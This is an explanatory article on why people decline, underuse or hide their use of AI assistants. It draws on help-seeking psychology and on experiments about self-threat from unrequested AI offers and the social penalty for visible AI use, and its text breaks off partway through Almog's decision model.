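# Why people decline or underuse help from AI assistants, and how assistants should offer it

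## Accepting, declining and underusing help: the basic concepts

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, that answer questions, draft text, write code and carry out tasks. People often don't use them, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes to their own disadvantage. Psychologists and sociologists were studying why people turn down useful help decades before these programs existed, and much of the subject's vocabulary comes from their work on help between people.

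Suppose a consultant has to prepare slides for a client meeting and can't think of any ideas. She could upload her data to ChatGPT in a minute, but she doesn't, and her presentation is weaker than it could have been. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked working adults to imagine a similar situation. Some read a version in which they turn to ChatGPT themselves, and others read one in which a message from ChatGPT pops up and offers to work on some ideas. Help is requested in the first version and unrequested in the second, meaning that the helper initiates it, either by offering and waiting for an answer or by going ahead at once. An assistant that can initiate help is called a proactive assistant.

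A log of the consultant's evening would show no click, but there are several possible reasons. She may never have tried the tool. She may have tried it in the spring, got a confident but wrong answer about a client's market, and stopped. She may use it most days and have declined it this once. Or she may have used it on her own phone without telling anyone, so the log doesn't include it. Uptake, the usual measure, is either the share of people who use available help or the share of moments of need in which it is used. Someone who declines every second offer counts as a user in the first measure, but only half the time in the second. An employer that can see only its own software will miss secret use in both measures.

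### Underuse and reasonable refusal

Underuse means not using help that would have served the person's own goals. An unused licence is therefore not enough to show underuse, even if the employer that paid for it wants every employee to use the assistant.

The consultant could have several good reasons not to use ChatGPT. It may be so poor at this kind of analysis that checking its work would take her longer than doing the analysis herself. The spreadsheet may contain figures that the client never agreed to share. She may be new to the job and want to learn how to find the main point in a table of numbers, or she may just enjoy that part of the work. In *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, a review of research mostly on schoolchildren, Nelson-Le Gall (1985) treats declining help as part of the skill of seeking it. Learners who are good at seeking help get it when they can't manage alone and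 otherwise decline it.

The same review describes the opposite failure, in which children sometimes keep working alone, without success, to delay being judged to have failed. A teacher who measures motivation by time spent on the task will rate them as highly motivated. Help avoidance means not asking for help when one knows, or should know, that one needs it. *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (Luik, Naruskov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who skips the question or writes down just any answer.

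The words "should know" matter because people have to notice a difficulty before they can decide what to do about it. A consultant who thinks her slides are fine has not meaningfully declined help. Nelson-Le Gall cites an experiment by Wood, Bruner and Ross in which three-year-olds needed the adult tutor most but also ignored the tutor most, while four- and five-year-olds used the tutor when they got stuck or wanted their solution checked.

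### Help as a mixed message

Even if she knows she is stuck, the tool is good and nothing prevents her from using it, she might still refuse. The older psychology of helping offers an explanation. Nadler (2020), in *Social Psychology of Helping Relations*, starts from people's needs to belong and to be independent. Help meets the need to belong because it expresses solidarity. But it conflicts with the need for independence, because giving help takes skill or resources, so the giver gains standing and the person who depends on the help loses some. Nadler writes that, to keep looking competent, people "often prefer to pay the price of continued hardships". For example, a new employee may turn down a colleague's help with a problem he can't solve alone, or a student struggling with the course material may ask nobody and risk failing.

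So help implies something about the recipient, and what it implies depends on who is helping. Fisher and Nadler's *Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient on Recipient's Reactions to Aid* found that aid from a similar person lowered recipients' self-esteem and self-confidence in the situation, while aid from a dissimilar person raised their self-esteem. This may be because people measure themselves against others like them. *Effect of donor resources on recipient self-esteem and self-help*, by the same two psychologists, compared rich and poor donors. People who received aid from a donor with ample resources thought less well of themselves than people who received none, but they also tended to do more to help themselves afterwards.

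We don't know where an AI assistant falls on these scales. It is very unlike a colleague, so the first result suggests that its help should be easy to accept. It also has enormous resources, so the second suggests that its help should hurt. Both predictions are inferences from aid between people, and they conflict.

The kind of help also matters. In *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations*, Nadler (2002) distinguishes autonomy-oriented help, which gives people the tools to solve their problem, from dependency-oriented help, which gives them the full solution. Offering tools implies that the recipient is capable, while offering a full solution implies that she has nothing to contribute. Nelson-Le Gall had earlier made a similar distinction between the kinds of help people seek. In executive help-seeking, a person wants somebody else to solve the problem, while in instrumental help-seeking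 she wants only enough help to continue alone, such as a hint or an explanation. "Make my slides" is an executive request and "why do renewals drop in March?" is an instrumental one, though the same assistant will answer either. Nelson-Le Gall does not treat executive requests as always wrong, and a consultant with an hour left may have no use for a lesson.

Liu, Chen and colleagues studied both kinds of request among employees in *Asking how to fish vs. asking for fish*. According to the University of Illinois' *How asking for help can benefit (or hurt) your job review* (2021), employees who asked in order to master a task felt more competent and got better ratings from their supervisors, while those who wanted the problem solved for them were seen as less competent by colleagues and supervisors. These are associations, and good employees may ask better questions. A helper also can't decide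 which kind of help people want. When the developers of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, changed it to give away the final answer about 85 percent less often, they noticed what looked like a rise in students passively fishing for answers, as they report in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026).

### Self-threat, face and stigma

Self-threat is the feeling that an event casts doubt on one's competence or independence. People can feel it even when no one is watching. The research that Nelson-Le Gall reviewed mostly suggests that it affects people with high self-esteem more than people with low self-esteem. In a 1972 experiment by Tessler and Schwartz, college students tried to identify instances of neurotic behavior in taped dialogues, after hearing that success depended on their own mental health and intelligence. They could consult a set of guidelines.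 Students with low self-esteem did so sooner and more often than students with high self-esteem, presumably because needing help clashed less with what they already believed about themselves. Because the help came from guidelines rather than a person, the experiment is a little closer to using software than most of this literature is. But it was a laboratory study with an unusual task, and Nelson-Le Gall warns against applying such findings to classrooms.

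Researchers have disagreed for about as long over whether it is worse to ask for help or to be offered it. In *Importance of Locus of Help Initiation and Type of Outcome*, Greenberg and Saxe (1975) had 149 students imagine that a classmate lent them a key library book. The students liked the lender better when they had asked for the book than when the classmate had offered it. On a ten-point scale, the ratings were 8.16 and 7.46 when the book proved useful, and 7.04 and 5.40 when it proved useless. In an earlier experiment by Broll and colleagues, people instead liked a helper less when they had to ask. Greenberg and Saxe's explanation is that Broll's participants needed a consultant's expertise on a hard logic problem, so asking meant admitting inferiority, whereas a classmate has a library book by luck. AI assistants mostly supply expertise, so if this explanation holds for software, asking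 them for help could also feel like admitting inferiority.

Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter, and saw it as on loan from society, which can take it back. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided it into positive face, the wish to be approved of, and negative face, the wish not to be imposed on. In their theory, even a kind offer is an imposition because it presses the hearer to decide whether to accept and so become indebted to the speaker, as Koutlaki (2002) explains in *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts*. Accepting the offer also threatens the hearer's negative face, according to *Social interaction and face*, an eLanguages teaching resource on the theory.

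Koutlaki set out to show that this is not universal. In the Persian conversations she recorded in Tehran and London, mostly among friends and relatives, offers raised the standing of both parties, because making them showed respect for a shared rule. She cites similar objections from scholars of Chinese and of Igbo. It's also unclear what a person could owe to a program. Owing nothing might make AI help easier to accept, but Harari and Amir argue that it makes the help harder to accept, because give-and-take is part of what makes a colleague's help comfortable and a program doesn't take part in it.

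Stigma is a mark of lower worth attached to a condition or behavior, whether others apply it or the person expects or accepts it. In *Stigma*, Goffman (1963) argued that it depends on the setting. In some American jobs people hid their lack of a college degree, and in others the few graduates hid that they had one. Using AI could likewise be routine in one office and shameful in another. Goffman also distinguished the discredited, whose difference is already known, from the discreditable, who can still conceal it. A consultant who uses ChatGPT on her own phone is in the second group, and she has to manage what her colleagues find out. Image concern means changing one's behavior because of what observers may conclude.

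People who worry about how they look to others may still turn to AI for help. Luik and colleagues surveyed 236 students on a university database course and found that those who felt threatened by asking for academic help reported using AI more often and for more kinds of activity. This is a correlation based on self-reports, but it fits the idea that chatbots appeal to students who dread raising their hand in class.

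### A simple decision rule

The choice also depends on self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can carry out a particular task. Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, distinguishes this from the belief that the task will bring the desired result. The consultant may be sure that ChatGPT produces good slides for people who know how to ask, but doubt that she is one of them. In Bandura's account, self-efficacy influences whether people start and how long they keep going, and those who give up early keep their low expectations because they never get the experience that would correct them. This applies to people who try an assistant once and stop.

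A small inequality puts these pieces side by side. It is a device for exposition, with invented numbers, and not a model that anyone has fitted to data. A person accepts help when

qV > e + s + r

where V is the value that the help would add if it worked, q is the believed chance that it works, e is the effort of using it, s is the cost to her view of herself and r is the expected cost to her reputation. Let V = 20, q = 0.8, e = 4, s = 3 and r = 10. The expected benefit is 16 and the costs come to 17, so the consultant declines. Now let her work where nobody will know or care, so that r = 0. The costs fall to 7 and she accepts. The tool is exactly as good as before.

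The same model can explain secret use. Suppose r is 10 because there is an even chance that colleagues find out, and a loss of 20 if they do. If using her own phone cuts that chance to one in ten, r drops to 2, the total downside is 9, and she accepts the help without telling anyone.

The rule also helps to show when a refusal is underuse. Suppose that after one bad afternoon she estimates q at 0.3 when it is really 0.8. She now expects a benefit of 6, less than the 7 she would lose in effort and self-view alone, so she declines even in private. She reasons correctly from a false belief and misses help that would have served her. Refusals made to protect her reputation are harder to classify. If her colleagues really would mark her down, refusing protects something she cares about, and it would be odd to call her mistaken. But the help would have served every goal she had in the task itself,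 so it seems best to count this as underuse and to look for the remedy among her colleagues.

Psychologists have developed fuller versions. The review *Antecedents of Instrumental Interpersonal Help-Seeking* (2013) covers features of the person, the task and the situation. Its diagram of interpersonal help-seeking sets the goals of completing the task and learning against those of protecting self-esteem and public image and avoiding indebtedness.

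The short rule leaves out several factors, most obviously habit, since people who have always made slides by hand may never weigh the alternatives. It includes distrust only through q, yet some people avoid an algorithm even after seeing it do better than a human, a reluctance known as algorithm aversion. The rule also treats s as fixed, although framing, meaning how an offer is worded and what it implies about the recipient, might change s even when the help is the same. Finally, it ignores that an offer can interrupt someone even if they decline it. Harari and Amir cite a workplace field study by Liao and colleagues in which proactive assistance risked interrupting people and often went unused.

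## How an offer of help affects a person's sense of competence

Suppose the consultant is working on her slides when ChatGPT offers, unprompted, to come up with some ideas. She feels a little insulted. The offer contains no criticism, so she must have inferred it. Psychologists have a fairly clear account of how a friendly offer can lead to a refusal.

People usually offer help to someone who seems to need it, so an unrequested offer suggests that the helper doubts the recipient can manage alone. Someone who asks for help doesn't have to wonder why it came. Sierksma and Shutts (2025) report in *The unintended negative consequences of help in childhood* that even young children take receiving help as a sign of incompetence, and know that other people do too.

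The judgment also has to concern something she values. She probably wouldn't mind an offer to fix the page numbers, but the client pays her to find the argument in the data. Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, a vignette experiment in which 135 people read about a situation and imagined themselves in it. Unrequested help from an AI program raised self-threat more when the task was important to people's identity.

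The person's skill at the task also matters. Parece, Ullman and Schulz, in *Intuitions about prosocial backfiring*, told children stories about a child who struggles with a task and gets help without asking. The six- and seven-year-olds expected the help to upset a character who was good at the task more than a beginner, but they didn't expect either to be very upset. On a scale from 0 (not upset) to 3 (very upset), their average rating was 0.9 for the skilled characters and 0.5 for the beginners.

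Finally, the consultant defends herself. According to self-affirmation theory, people want to see themselves as capable and react defensively when something casts doubt on that. She can refuse the help to show that she doesn't need it, or she can dismiss the helper as a busybody or a gimmicky program whose opinion doesn't matter much. Either response protects her self-image but leaves the slides unchanged.

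Harari studied this among human colleagues before she turned to AI. With Michael Parke and Jennifer Carson Marr, she ran two experiments with imagined workplaces, a study of workers' recalled experiences, and a field study of consultants at a multinational firm. According to Maryland Smith's *When Helping Hurts the Helpers and How to Avoid It* (2021), employees in all four studies were more likely to find unrequested help threatening when it came from someone of higher status, and they then thought less of the helper. Peers could cause the same reaction, but subordinates didn't. Marr attributes this to people suspecting that a boss or a peer wants to correct them or challenge their position in the group.

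### Unrequested help from ChatGPT and from a colleague

ChatGPT might not raise this suspicion, because it has no rank or position to defend in the office. Harari and Amir tested this. In their first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation with help from either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor, who wrote over Microsoft Teams. In half of the versions, the participant asked for help and the helper agreed. In the other half, the helper wrote first, with "Hey, let me help you with this", and suggested uploading the data. Participants then rated five statements about the helper, such as "Makes me question my competence", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average was their self-threat score.

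The second experiment had 571 participants and only AI helpers. Harari and Amir preregistered it, publicly recording their plan before collecting the data. The assistant this time was a PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI. It either responded to a request, made the same offer as before followed by "Would you like me to proceed?", or said "I took the liberty of helping you with this" and attached a finished draft.

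The table gives the average ratings, all on scales from 1 to 7.

| Helper and kind of help | Self-threat | Willingness to accept | Expected usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 | 5.79 |
| Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 | 5.44 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 | 5.31 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 | 5.08 |
| PPointAI, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 | 5.52 |
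| PPointAI, offers and asks | 2.93 | 4.88 | 5.27 |
| PPointAI, goes ahead | 2.84 | 5.08 | 5.38 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help, whoever the helper was, but the difference was much larger for the colleague (d of about 0.81) than for ChatGPT (about 0.24). Here d is the difference divided by the typical spread of the answers (the pooled standard deviation). By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

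If we picked one person at random from the unrequested group and one from the requested group, the person who got unrequested help would feel more threatened about 72 percent of the time when the help came from a colleague, and about 57 percent of the time when it came from ChatGPT. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent, so the effect of an unrequested AI offer is real but small. The average participant also disagreed with the threatening statements in every condition, since all the scores are well below the midpoint of 4.

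The effect of offering first was smaller for ChatGPT mainly because asking ChatGPT for help was already more threatening than asking Taylor. That difference had a d of about 0.50, twice the effect of ChatGPT offering first. Unrequested offers from ChatGPT and Taylor were about equally threatening, with scores of 2.70 and 2.83, a difference that could easily be chance. An assistant that always waits for a request would therefore avoid only part of the problem.

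Harari and Amir plausibly attribute this to the lack of give-and-take with a program, but they didn't measure it. Another explanation is also possible, because two of the five statements in their scale are about losing status. Some participants may have worried about what colleagues think of people who use AI. In the decision rule, that worry belongs under r, the harm to reputation, not s, the harm to self-view.

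### How much of the reluctance comes from self-threat

Harari and Amir also tested whether self-threat explains why people were less willing to accept unrequested help. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much an unrequested offer raises self-threat and how much willingness falls as self-threat rises, then multiplies the two to get an indirect effect. In the first experiment, each additional point of self-threat was associated with 0.42 points less willingness to accept the help and 0.27 points less expected usefulness. People who felt more threatened were also less inclined to recommend that their company keep using the technology. The indirect effects on all three outcomes were statistically significant, and the second experiment produced the same pattern.

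The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop in willingness self-threat explains. ChatGPT's unrequested offer raised self-threat by 0.33 points, which multiplied by 0.42 gives an expected drop of 0.14 points. Willingness actually fell by 0.52 points, from 5.43 to 4.91, so self-threat accounts for about a quarter of the drop. It accounts for a little over half of the drop for Taylor and roughly half for PPointAI. These shares are approximate because the 0.42 is an average over people who read about ChatGPT and people who read about Taylor.

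The rest of the drop must have other causes. The message interrupts people and may make them feel less in control, and they may doubt that a program that hasn't seen their data can help. Part of the drop may also come from the scenarios themselves. People who have just imagined asking for help would find it odd to say they'd turn it down, so willingness was bound to be high in the requested versions.

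The mediation result is also weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because Harari and Amir could randomly assign who read about an unrequested offer but not who felt threatened. A participant who already disliked ChatGPT might report more threat and less willingness for that reason alone. The ratings of Microsoft Teams suggest that general irritation played some role. In the Taylor versions, the question about recommending a technology was about Teams, which had only carried the message, and Taylor's unrequested offer lowered those ratings too, from about 80 to 73.

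### Asking permission didn't help

Harari and Amir found no sign that an offer of help is less threatening than help that simply arrives. They had predicted that it might be, and designers often assume that a program can avoid offense by asking before it acts. Compared with requested help, PPointAI's help was more threatening both when it asked "Would you like me to proceed?" (d of about 0.35) and when it went ahead without asking (d of 0.29). The difference between these two versions was not statistically significant, and the offer was the slightly more threatening of the two.

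Given the precision of the experiment, the true benefit of asking is unlikely to be more than about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, though the result doesn't rule out a small benefit. Such a limited effect makes sense if the threat comes from the implied judgment. By the time the consultant reads the question, she has already read the program's offer to help, and saying no doesn't undo that. Asking is still worthwhile for other reasons, since she may not want a program to open her client's data. The experiment also tested only one way of asking, so a differently worded offer could do better.

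Participants in both experiments responded to imagined situations and received no actual help. A real pop-up in the middle of a sentence might annoy people more than an imagined one, but they might immediately forgive one that offered an excellent idea. People may also stop noticing an assistant's offers after seeing many of them. Since participants only reported what they would do, the experiments can't show that self-threat makes people use AI less.

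The study's use of a single task, preparing a presentation, also limits its findings. Harari and Amir note that presentations are public and open to judgment, so they may be more threatening than private or routine work. But the participants included delivery drivers, electricians and cashiers, who may take no professional pride in making slides, so the scenario may have understated how threatened they would feel by an offer of help in their own trade. All the participants worked in the United States, and customs about offering help differ between countries.

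### Offers from an assistant that is better than you

Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, used a task closer to a professional skill. They asked 92 participants to imagine taking longer than usual to code a new feature. In one version of the scenario, participants remembered an assistant called CoCreator and asked it to take over. In the other, CoCreator wrote first: "I have noticed that you are taking more time than usual". CoCreator came close to saying that the participant needed help, whereas the consultant had to infer this from ChatGPT's behavior.

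Participants who read the unrequested version reported a greater loss of confidence in their skills (4.21 against 3.45 on a seven-point scale, d of about 0.39) and less satisfaction with the system (d of about 0.60). In both versions, CoCreator would share its code with the team without the participant reviewing it, which is a more drastic handover than letting ChatGPT suggest ideas. The experiment is also small, so the true effects could be much larger or smaller.

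Unrequested help also lowered confidence more among participants who rated their knowledge of AI higher. For each extra point on the seven-point knowledge scale, the effect grew by about 0.7 points. Harari and Amir describe this as a finding about how knowledgeable the AI seemed, but the questionnaire items were about participants' own knowledge, such as "I know pretty much about AI". Perhaps people who know the technology well take its offers of help more seriously.

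Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023), in *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*, varied the AI's competence in an experiment with 199 software developers. Unrequested help caused self-threat only when the AI was more competent than the developer. This resembles the finding that subordinates' offers of help didn't threaten their bosses. Greater competence in an AI may have the same effect as higher status in a colleague.

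If so, making an assistant better raises both the benefit of accepting help, because the help is more likely to work, and s, the decision rule's term for the harm to the person's self-view. The people who could gain most from a very capable assistant might then be the ones who find its offers hardest to accept. This may not last, since few people feel diminished by a calculator, and people may likewise stop comparing themselves with AI once it is far enough ahead. No experiment has yet followed the same people long enough to find out.

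### What happens when people really receive unrequested help

Some of the best evidence on actual help comes from children. In *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, Sierksma and Brummelman (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine. The children tried six puzzles on a computer, which told them all that they had got three right. They then heard that a researcher was considering whether they needed help. The computer announced that they would get the correct answer to the next puzzle, a hint, or no help. This was presented as the researcher's decision but was actually random.

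Across the three experiments, children who got help felt less good at the task than those who got none, by about 0.3 points on a six-point scale. They also thought they needed more help, by 0.7 to 0.8 points. In the third experiment, they preferred easier tasks afterwards. About 26 percent of those who had been given the answer misreported what help they had received, mostly by saying they had received none, compared with 5 percent of the children without help.

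Surprisingly, a hint lowered children's confidence as much as the full answer did, although Nadler's distinction between autonomy-oriented and dependency-oriented help suggests that a hint should reflect better on their ability. The children did dislike getting the answer more than getting a hint. But in both cases an adult had decided that they needed help, and that may have mattered more than the kind of help they got. This fits Harari and Amir's finding that it hardly mattered whether the helper offered help or just gave it.

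The effects were modest, and they mostly did not appear in the experiment that the researchers ran online during the pandemic. The comparison group may also make them look a bit larger, because children in that group heard that they needed no help, a small compliment that could have raised their confidence. Applying the result to adults using an AI assistant requires a fairly large inference, since the participants were children who believed that a human expert had assessed them.

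### How confidence affects the use of AI

An offer of help can change a person's confidence, but confidence also affects whether people want help in the first place, and it matters what they are confident about. The consultant has one belief about whether she can make good slides and another about whether she can get good slides out of ChatGPT.

A person who is confident at a task, such as making slides, is probably less likely to accept help, because she expects it to add less and because an offer conflicts more with her view of herself. Declining is right if she really is good at the task, but if she overrates herself, she will underuse help. Someone with little confidence in the task has more to gain from help and, judging by the students with low self-esteem in Tessler and Schwartz's study, less self-image to protect.

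Confidence in using AI tools effectively, called *AI self-efficacy*, works the other way. *Understanding the usefulness–risk paradox in AI writing tool adoption* argues that students who have it are more likely to know how to phrase a request and what to do with the answer, so they should find the tools easier and more useful. In the decision rule, this means a lower e and a higher q. *When does ChatGPT help or hinder?*, a review of 26 studies of college students learning English, describes a study of 429 students in which those with more AI self-efficacy were less anxious and had a better attitude to the tool, which in turn were associated with using it more. But this is a correlation, and people also become confident by using a tool, so greater use could be causing the confidence.

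People who doubt both their own ability and their ability to use AI may be the most likely to miss out on its help, because they need it most and expect the least from it. People who doubt their own ability but trust the AI may instead accept whatever it produces. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, summarized in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), people with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its work. Those with more confidence in themselves, or in their ability to judge the AI's output, reported thinking more critically.

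Doubts about using AI can be moral as well as practical. In *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg*, Aal, Aal and colleagues (2025) describe their own experiences as academics. One of them, who has used AI heavily since 2023, felt guilty at first even when only playing with it, and the guilt changed as he began using it for practical work. Another still feels deeply uncomfortable using it for professional tasks. These few accounts can't show how common such feelings are, but they show that doubts about using AI may include a sense of cheating as well as incompetence.

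### How using AI changes confidence afterwards

In Bandura's theory, people gain self-efficacy mainly by succeeding at a task themselves. If AI does the task, it's less clear what they learn from the success. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), which discusses students' professional communication, gives the example of a student who lets AI write an email and gets a warm reply. She learns that the AI writes good emails but not whether she can, so she gains confidence in the tool rather than in herself.

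Yidan Yin of Penn State and three colleagues tested this in an experiment comparing two ways of using AI. They recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, and gave them writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first task, some participants wrote without AI, some worked on their own ideas with AI, and some copied and pasted the AI's output. Everyone did the second task without AI. After each task, participants rated their self-efficacy (here, their confidence that they could do the task without AI), how meaningful the work was and how much they felt the text was theirs.

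According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, people who copied and pasted the AI's output felt nearly 20 percent less ownership than those who wrote by hand, and nearly 10 percent less self-efficacy and meaning. People who worked with the AI didn't differ meaningfully from those who wrote by hand, so the loss came from handing over the task, not from using AI itself.

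After the first task, participants who had copied reported up to 29 percent more enjoyment and satisfaction with the result than those who had written by hand. The advantage disappeared when they had to write the second text themselves. Their satisfaction was then 21 percent lower than that of people who had written by hand all along, and their self-efficacy and sense of meaning were still lower too. Perhaps their own text looked poor next to the polished one they had just pasted.

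The experiment doesn't fully support the Penn State researchers' conclusion that returning to manual work doesn't easily undo the damage. The whole session took 20 to 30 minutes, so the second measurement shows how people felt only a few minutes later. Those who wrote the first text by hand also had one more round of practice, which could explain part of the remaining gap. The researchers told people to copy and paste, whereas someone who chooses to let AI write a dull email, and spends the time on work she cares about, may feel no worse about her abilities. The percentages also depend on where the rating scale starts, so they are hard to compare with the standardized differences above.

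*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted and manual work among 408 people and also found that AI reduced meaning and ownership, though less so for people who were very satisfied with their jobs. This supports the findings on meaning and ownership but not the one on self-efficacy.

In Sarah Baldeo's survey of 1,923 adults in Canada and the United States, people who accepted AI output passively were less confident in their own reasoning, while those who challenged it or added their own research felt more confident (*Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality*, The Star, 2026). *How the use of artificial intelligence harms college students’ ability to learn* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similar pattern among college students who copy answers without checking them. Neither survey shows whether copying lowers confidence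 or whether people with little confidence copy more, though both are probably true to some extent.

Results in design work are less favorable to AI. *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) found that students' general belief in their own creativity fell when they used AI, compared with a group that didn't. Their confidence in the specific task didn't improve either, although the novices' designs seemed to get better. Students may have credited the AI for the better designs. They also tended to be more frustrated, so trouble with the software could be another reason.

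*Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) reports the one result in the opposite direction. People with full AI assistance averaged 82 on a measure of writing self-efficacy, and people without AI averaged 62. But this was a pilot with 13 participants, and the comparison is between four people and two, so the results are compatible with a big benefit, no effect or a moderate harm.

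Losing confidence can lead a person to use an assistant more. A consultant who feels insulted by a pop-up offering help may decline it, but after a month of pasting ChatGPT's slides into her presentations, she may doubt that she can make them herself and use ChatGPT even more. An employer looking at the usage log would see a success. Whether she is better off depends on what she wanted from the help and whether she still gets to do the parts of the work she was proud of.

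## Being seen to use AI at work

The consultant might happily accept ChatGPT's help at home but avoid it when her manager can see her screen, because image concern, unlike self-threat, depends on having an audience.

When an employee makes good slides on her own, her manager can credit her skill and effort. But if she used ChatGPT, it may have done most of the work, and the manager can't tell how much. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, call this attributional ambiguity. AI reduces the effort and ability that a good result requires, so a manager can learn less from the result about the person who produced it.

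In an invented example, half of the firm's consultants are strong and half are weak. Without AI, strong consultants make good slides 80 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent. A manager who sees good slides and knows nothing else about the consultant should then think there is an 80 percent chance that the consultant is strong. With AI, the rates rise to 90 and 70 percent, and that chance falls to 56 percent.

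That estimate is still above the 50 percent the manager started with. In this calculation, good slides never count against her, however much the AI contributed. To think worse of her than of a consultant picked at random, the manager must also infer something bad from her decision to use AI, for example that people use it because they are lazy or can't do the work themselves. That inference may be wrong, since ambitious people also use AI to get more done.

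### How people judge colleagues who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. Reif became interested in the subject after employees at several organizations told her they hesitated to use AI because of the social dynamics, not the quality of its output (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*).

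In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to find them lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

The second experiment suggests they were right to worry. About 1,200 participants read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a coworker, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. Help from a coworker also makes it unclear who did the work, so this can't fully explain the lower ratings unless people assume AI does a much larger share. The descriptions varied the employee's age, gender and occupation, and none of these changed this pattern.

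In the third experiment, participants acting as hiring managers chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, and their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while managers who often used it tended to prefer daily users. In the fourth, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual tasks, such as handwriting notes, or digital ones, such as sending personalized emails. Participants who didn't use AI were more likely to think that AI users were lazy and therefore a poor fit, especially for the manual tasks. But for digital tasks that clearly suited AI, the penalty disappeared and AI users seemed a slightly better fit.

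People who use AI probably know how much work it leaves to the user, which would explain why they are less likely to assume that other users are lazy. But Reif and colleagues couldn't randomly assign people to be AI users, and those who choose to use it may differ in other ways. The participants also judged strangers from brief descriptions. As Reif told Dolan, the experiments can't show what happens when someone with a long reputation for hard work starts using AI. A manager who has watched the consultant answer clients' questions for five years has better evidence of her ability than one set of slides.

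In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers a piece of Python code and said another engineer had written it, either with or without AI. The code was always the same, but the engineers rated its author's competence 9 percent lower on average when they believed AI had helped. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, unlike in Reif and colleagues' second experiment. Perhaps engineers who can't tell how much of the code is a colleague's own rely on stereotypes about who is good at programming.

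### A field experiment on visible AI use

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether workers use AI less when somebody is watching. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort 50 blurred photos into 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. For each photo, the worker picked a category and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could keep the original answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

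The job paid $10, and 30 percent of the workers would be offered the chance to repeat it for $20, based partly on scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to look for people who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. A randomly chosen third learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The rest learned that the specialist would also see how often they changed their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation.

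Workers in the private group switched to the AI's answer on 30.5 percent of the photos, and those in the visible groups on 26.2 percent. These figures include photos on which the worker and the AI already agreed. When they disagreed, workers switched 64 percent of the time in private and 8 percentage points less often when the specialist could see it. Final accuracy was 79.1 percent in the private group and 76.4 percent in the visible groups, even though the specialist's stated job was to reward correct answers.

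Workers in the visible groups didn't make up for it in other ways. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. To check this, Almog randomly reversed 14 percent of the private group's switches. The average improvement from seeing the AI's recommendations fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the visible groups' 20.3.

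Almog also tried to reassure people. Half of the workers whose switching was visible read that the specialist already knew all candidates had a solid record on Upwork. This half used the AI no more than the other half did. Many said afterwards that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by relying less on AI.

### What the workers were afraid of

After the task, workers chose one of three sentences for the public feedback on their Upwork profile. One praised their effort, one their skill, and one their confidence in their own judgment. In the private group, 12 percent chose the one about confidence. In the visible groups, where workers heard that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average, 26 percent chose it. Almog concludes that workers fear that relying on AI makes them look unsure of their own judgment.

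That is probably part of the answer, but effort was still the most popular choice in the visible groups, at 49 percent. The instructions also reminded these workers that heavy AI use might concern future employers, which may have caused some of the worry the experiment measured. A later questionnaire supports Almog's reading. When 283 of the workers rated how important it was to signal each trait, confidence in their judgment ranked last for work in general but first for work with AI.

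The workers' fears matched how they judged others. Almog asked 93 returning workers from the visible groups to score 20 profiles of other workers, each showing the person's accuracy and how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The evaluators could earn more by giving high scores to people who would be accurate later. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about 1 point on a 100-point scale, and an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Three additional switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Having recently done the same job under the same scrutiny didn't make the evaluators more lenient.

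Almog's model of the decision shows how such a penalty can change behavior. Let p be the worker's confidence in the first answer, κ the chance that the AI is right and λ the penalty for switching, measured in accuracy. The worker should switch when

p < κ − λ

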